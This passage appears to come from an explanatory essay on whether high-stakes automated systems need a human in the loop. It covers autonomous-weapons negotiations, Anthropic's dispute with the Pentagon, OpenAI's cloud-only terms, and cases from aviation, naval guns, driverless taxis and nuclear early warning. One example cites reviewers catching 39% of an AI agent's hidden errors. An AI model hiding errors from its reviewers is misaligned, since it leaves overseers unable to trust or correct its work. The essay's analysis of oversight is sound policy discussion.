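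The American objections are the best documented. At the March 2026 session, over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, or of judgment and control, throughout a weapon's life. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Its delegates argue that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, and that no single standard suits every weapon. They add that fixed standards would restrict law-abiding armies but not their enemies.

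The objection to a single standard holds if the standard is human approval of every shot, since missile defence couldn't meet it. But the Lieber Institute goes too far in suggesting that requiring meaningful human control could force operators to stay in constant manual mode. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander can have meaningful control without approving each target, and the ICRC's proposal already treats different weapons differently. The argument about enemies applies more to a rule that one country adopts alone than to a treaty. But a treaty would help only if rivals joined and complied, and compliance is hard to verify when it depends on a software setting.

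Nobody knows yet how the new instrument will define an autonomous weapon, what it will require of humans, or whether it will bind anyone. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accept it, and the convention has no inspectors. If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. That treaty has made the mines much less acceptable, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons could also stay out of a similar treaty on those weapons.

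### Can a supplier refuse to let an army use its AI?

While governments argued over rules, the AI company Anthropic tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude its products. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business.

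Anthropic argues that AI isn't yet reliable enough to attack without a human involved. The behaviour of its Mythos 5 in cybersecurity tests supports this, but the argument is weaker for narrower software, such as a missile-defence program. The objection is also temporary, since Hiebert reports that Anthropic would reconsider if its models could be trusted not to hit civilians or friendly soldiers by mistake. Better reliability wouldn't satisfy people who oppose autonomous weapons because of human dignity.

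The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. A private company has no democratic mandate to veto a lawful operation, and its restrictions could make a system fail at a bad moment. Ukraine's drone units learned how much they depended on a supplier when their Starshield connections began to drop. But a limit both sides know about in advance is much less dangerous than a surprise shutdown. A commander who knows that Claude won't run an autonomous weapon can use something else. The Pentagon could also have accepted the restriction on weapons and demanded a guarantee against sudden changes to the model.

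The courts have split on the designation, which Hegseth made under two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck it down under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

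Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use it. The ruling didn't decide whether AI is reliable enough to control weapons. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions.

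On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief by 17 former officials who had served under both parties. They argue that Hegseth announced his decision before completing the legally required review, as he made the formal determination four days later. They also warn that the ruling discourages companies from adding safeguards, because the Pentagon could punish them for any it dislikes. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the court on November 18 to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case,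 because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

NSPM-11 extends the Pentagon's position to other suppliers. Small Wars Journal reports that contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without the government's approval. That demand is reasonable, but another clause is much broader. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* quotes an order to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. A company may still refuse to support autonomous weapons, but it risks losing its military business.

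### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth announced his decision on Anthropic. OpenAI's national security chief said the Pentagon may use its models only through the cloud, which means they run on remote servers. She argued that this rules out autonomous weapons, because they need to run their AI on board. Hiebert reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supplies its Grok model to the military.

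OpenAI can enforce the cloud restriction without trusting the Pentagon, as long as it controls the servers and doesn't hand over the model. The restriction should keep its models out of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model on a distant server can still choose targets and send them to a connected weapon. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran, as part of the Maven targeting system. Where the model ran did not determine whether a human properly checked each of those targets.

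The Lieber Institute reports that OpenAI's agreement also refers to the Pentagon's existing policy on human control. If that policy is Directive 3000.09, the reference adds little, because the Directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack and the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite it.

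## Should every high-stakes system keep a human in the loop?

Some machines should act without waiting for a human. A fighter jet that pulls itself out of a dive can save a pilot who has passed out, and he would die if the software had to wait for his approval. But for nuclear weapons, the case for always requiring a human decision is very strong.

### A human, a machine, and a machine that needs approval

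Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks on supply trucks, and 50 of them (5%) would hit the wrong vehicle. A careful reviewer who catches 60% of these errors leaves 20, or 2% of the proposed attacks. A hurried reviewer who catches 10% leaves 45, or 4.5%. A reviewer who did as well as the programmers who caught 39% of an AI agent's hidden errors would leave about 30, or 3%.

Reviewers also block correct attacks by mistake, and some trucks drive away while the reviewers are deciding. The table adds invented figures for both problems, and for a person who does the whole job without software. Each truck that escapes counts as 1 unit of harm, and each wrongful attack counts as 100.

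| Arrangement | Wrongful attacks | Correct attacks wrongly blocked | Trucks lost through delay | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Machine with a hurried reviewer | 45 | 19 | 10 | 4,529 |
| Human alone | 40 | 50 | 250 | 4,300 |
| Machine with a careful reviewer | 20 | 95 | 100 | 2,195 |

Careful review is best here by a wide margin, while hurried review is only a little better than none. Compared with the machine alone, careful review prevents 30 wrongful attacks but lets 195 more trucks escape, so it is worth having if a wrongful attack is more than 6.5 times as bad as an escaped truck (195 ÷ 30).

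Now suppose the software proposes shots at incoming missiles, and waiting for the careful reviewer delays 400 correct shots until they are too late, rather than 100. Review still prevents 30 wrongful shots, but it lets 495 missiles through. Review is worth having only if a wrongful shot is more than 16.5 times as bad as a missed missile. A wrongful shot is unlikely to be that much worse over an empty sea, but it quite possibly is near a busy airport.

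Better software also weakens the case for review. If only 0.5% of the proposed truck attacks were wrong, the same careful reviewer would prevent 3 wrongful attacks and still let about 200 trucks escape. The threshold would rise from 6.5 to about 67. This is the deferral rule applied to a whole system instead of a single decision, so always requiring a human in the loop can't be right for every machine unless acting wrongly is always far worse than failing to act.

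### Fighter jets that take over from their pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an American F-16 or F-35 that is about to fly into the ground. Its computer uses the jet's position and a stored terrain map to keep calculating the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that moment. When that path almost touches the ground, the pilot has no time left to react, so the software makes the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

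Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes an F-16 trainee who lost consciousness when a hard turn drained blood from the brain, and who survived because the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet up. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have a reason to advertise it. Some of these pilots might have recovered without it, though an unconscious pilot could not.

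The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98).

Engineers tested the system heavily before the Air Force relied on it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in one series of test flights. Air Combat Command says the system is designed to activate only when the plane would otherwise crash, so pilots have little reason to switch it off. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog, so a conscious pilot is on the loop.

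### The Überlingen collision

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells the pilots what to do but usually leaves the flying to them. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange signals and choose opposite manoeuvres, ordering one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On July 1, 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS instructed a Russian passenger jet to climb and a DHL cargo jet to descend, but an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the Russian crew received the two instructions almost simultaneously. They followed the controller's and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), lists 71 deaths.

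The inquiry found that the collision would not have happened if both crews had followed TCAS, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The Russian crew had no clear rule to follow. The TCAS guide for pilots called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, so a crew could reasonably think the controller came first. In November 2003 the UN's aviation agency gave TCAS orders precedence over a controller's.

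In this case, a second opinion from a human was worse than none because the controller didn't know what TCAS had ordered. The two TCAS units had coordinated their orders, which protects people only if both crews obey. Pilots still carry out the manoeuvre on most airliners, so the case supports giving the machine's judgement priority in an emergency, but not removing people from the cockpit.

### Guns that defend ships

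The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. In January 2024 Yemen's Houthi movement fired a missile at the destroyer *Gravely*, and the ship's Phalanx shot it down after it came within about a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in just over five seconds.

On May 17, 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it had no chance of stopping either missile. Even if it had been active, it might not have stopped both, partly because the ship's structure blocked its view ahead.

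The automatic mode has also made mistakes. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy radar. A few rounds hit the *Missouri* but killed nobody. The same kind of automation did far more harm on land in 2003, when Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Ships at sea can often keep friendly aircraft out of the gun's range, so speed and course are a much better guide for identifying missiles there.

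### Driverless taxis and the people who advise them

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes its own crash figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 crashes instead of 58.

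The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, largely supports Waymo's claims, though it relied on the company's mileage figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles. It reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

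These comparisons have several limits:

- **Roads:** both leave out freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).
- **Empty cars:** a driverless taxi often has nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.
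- **Human drivers:** the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. A sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.
- **Deaths:** Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's whole distance. That is too few for a useful comparison.

Waymo has a good reply to the point about empty cars. Its crashes also set off 82% fewer airbags, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The safety advantage on city streets is probably large, although its exact size is uncertain.

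These cars still get some help from people. A Waymo in a confusing situation can send a question to a remote worker, who advises it but doesn't steer. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, the car sent a worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and this mistake led the car to drive past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though it hit nobody.

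Waymo's software also has faults. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that federal regulators are examining whether a 2025 update succeeded in stopping Waymo's cars from passing school buses, since most of the reported cases came after it.

Freeways have been harder still. On November 11, 2026, California banned driverless Waymos from its freeways, though they may still use ordinary streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three had driven into an active construction zone and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already made changes after similar incidents in May.

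A driverless car that is unsure can usually stop, but stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 serious crashes and found that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a Waymo that had entered a freeway by mistake stopped in the right lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

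### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX airliner shows how badly automatic action can go wrong. Its large engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose back down. Two sensors on the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 sent the plane's MCAS software a false reading that the nose was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots kept pulling it back up until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On March 10, 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

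Both crews could have stopped MCAS with a pair of switches, so they were formally on the loop. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after using the switches, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct its tail by hand.

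If MCAS had needed approval before pushing the nose down, both crews would probably have refused, because they could see that the nose wasn't too high. Boeing instead revised the software to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree, and act only once each time the angle gets too high. Pilots now learn about MCAS in training. American regulators accepted the changes in November 2020 without requiring pilots to approve each action.

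### Why some automatic systems work

Five features explain much of the difference between the successes and the failures. The table also includes a weapon that searches a town for enemy fighters.

| System | How it measures the hazard | Conditions | Testing | Safe choice when unsure | Does it choose whom to kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Position compared with a terrain map | Mountains don't move | About 1,600 recoveries in one test series | Leave the pilot flying | No |
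| Ship's gun at sea | Speed and course from radar | Fairly stable if friendly aircraft stay away | Decades of live firing | None, because a missile may hit | No, but it can hit an aircraft by mistake |
| Driverless taxi on city streets | Cameras, radar and lasers | Varied but mostly familiar | Hundreds of millions of miles | Usually to stop | No |
| 737 MAX before the fix | One sensor | Stable until the sensor failed | Reportedly no test flight with a false reading | To switch off, but it kept acting | No |
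| Weapon searching a town for fighters | Appearance and behaviour, often ambiguous | Changing, with an enemy trying to fool it | No representative test exists | Hold fire | Yes |

The 737 MAX had several of the right features, but it failed because nothing checked the sensor's measurement and the software kept acting on it. A regulator therefore has to ask what happens when a sensor is wrong, and can't approve a system simply because it belongs to a good category, such as "flight safety".

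A safe option, which the ship's gun lacks, can support either side of the debate. It makes automation safer, because software can stop when its confidence is low. It also makes waiting for a human less harmful, which is a reason to require approval for the weapon in the last row.

### Why nuclear launch is the best case for "always"

Early-warning systems use satellites and radar to look for missile launches. Suppose one gives a false alarm once a year, while a real attack happens once in 1,000 years. Even if it never misses a real attack, about 1,000 of its 1,001 alarms over that time will be false. A computer that launched missiles after every alarm would almost certainly start a war by mistake long before it responded to a real attack.

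Better software could reject many false alarms, but nobody could test it properly because there are no records of real nuclear attacks. A single wrongful launch could kill millions of people. A country with missile submarines at sea can also wait, because the submarines would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate hours or days later.

Supporters of automatic retaliation reply that waiting may not be possible. A surprise attack could kill a country's leaders and cut its communications, and an enemy who expected this to work might be tempted to try it. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an automated American response on these grounds. But a government can preserve its ability to retaliate by authorizing officers in advance to act if they lose contact with its leaders. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet leaders considered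 a fully automatic system and chose one that left the final decision to officers in a deep bunker.

### What Stanislav Petrov did in 1983

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm. He distrusted the new system, ground radar showed nothing, and he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

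The incident doesn't prove that a war would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, though people often say that he saved the world. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm his warning. Much of the story also rests on his own later account, in which he said that he hadn't been sure.

Petrov's decision does show that a person can use knowledge the software lacks. He knew that five missiles would be a strange way to start a nuclear war. But a different officer might have passed the warning on, and people can also cause false alarms. In November 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. In both cases, independent evidence mattered at least as much as the person who checked it.

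### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

Promises to keep a human in the loop on nuclear weapons differ in scope. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would do so "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi mentioned only the *decision* to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's job was to inform a decision, so software could replace an officer like him without breaking the 2024 promise. The president would still decide, but might have only a few minutes and no independent way to check the warning.

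Diplomats made several more statements in 2025 and 2026 but produced no binding rule among the nuclear powers. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025 (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces. Sethi and Samudra (2026) report that proposals for human control initially had unusually broad support at the conference.

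The Arms Control Association's survey, last reviewed in July 2026, found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to enforce the principle. The Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and for an end to military plans that depend on rapid retaliation. The second proposal may matter more. If a president could safely wait a day instead of having to decide before the missiles land, there would be more time to question the software and check whether the attack was real.

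### A fixed rule or case-by-case permission?

A fixed rule would require a human to approve every action of a certain kind. Case-by-case permission would instead let a regulator or review board allow a particular system to act alone in particular conditions after it passes suitable tests.

Supporters of a fixed rule say it is easier to verify than a permission. An inspector only has to check whether a person approved each target, and a secure record could contain the approver's name, the time and the picture on the screen. To verify a permission, the inspector must also know which conditions the tests covered and whether the system stayed within them. Opponents reply that an army can alter its records, and that a record of a button press doesn't show that anyone thought about the decision. Both objections are right, but they also apply to permissions, which depend on honest records too.

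A fixed rule should also resist gradual erosion. Suppose a review board accepts each new weapon if its error rate is no more than 10% higher than that of the last one it approved. After seven such decisions, the accepted error rate can almost double (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), though no single increase looked reckless. Defenders of permission reply that a fixed rule can erode even if its wording stays the same. If the time for each approval falls from ten minutes to 20 seconds, the army still complies, but the reviewers catch far fewer mistakes. The rule could address this by requiring a minimum amount of time and information for each approval, though that would also make it harder to negotiate.

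The main argument for letting some high-stakes systems run without a human in the loop is that always requiring one causes preventable deaths where machines do better than people. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars were only 10% safer than human drivers and covered a quarter of all miles, they would prevent about 1,000 of those deaths each year (40,000 × 0.25 × 0.1). Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

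Supporters of a fixed rule can accept this for cars and still reject it for weapons. Waymo's evidence comes from millions of miles on public roads, where few people are trying to trick the cars into killing someone. An army can't collect similar evidence before a war. The argument from battlefield speed also doesn't apply to most attacks on people.

A careful review board might therefore reject the same weapons as a fixed rule would. The two sides still disagree about whether better test results should later change the answer. They shouldn't for nuclear launch, because no test could provide the necessary evidence. Someone who objects to a weapon that searches for people on grounds of dignity would reject it whatever the tests showed, while someone concerned only with civilian deaths would have to accept it if the evidence became good enough.

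Permission to operate without a human in the loop also requires someone who can withdraw it. California's regulator could ban Waymo from freeways because it knew about the incidents, had legal power over the company and didn't depend on it for transport. The Pentagon reviews its own autonomous weapons, so its review lacks that independence. Until an outside body can inspect those weapons and stop their use, a fixed rule requiring a human in the loop is safer for weapons that search for people.
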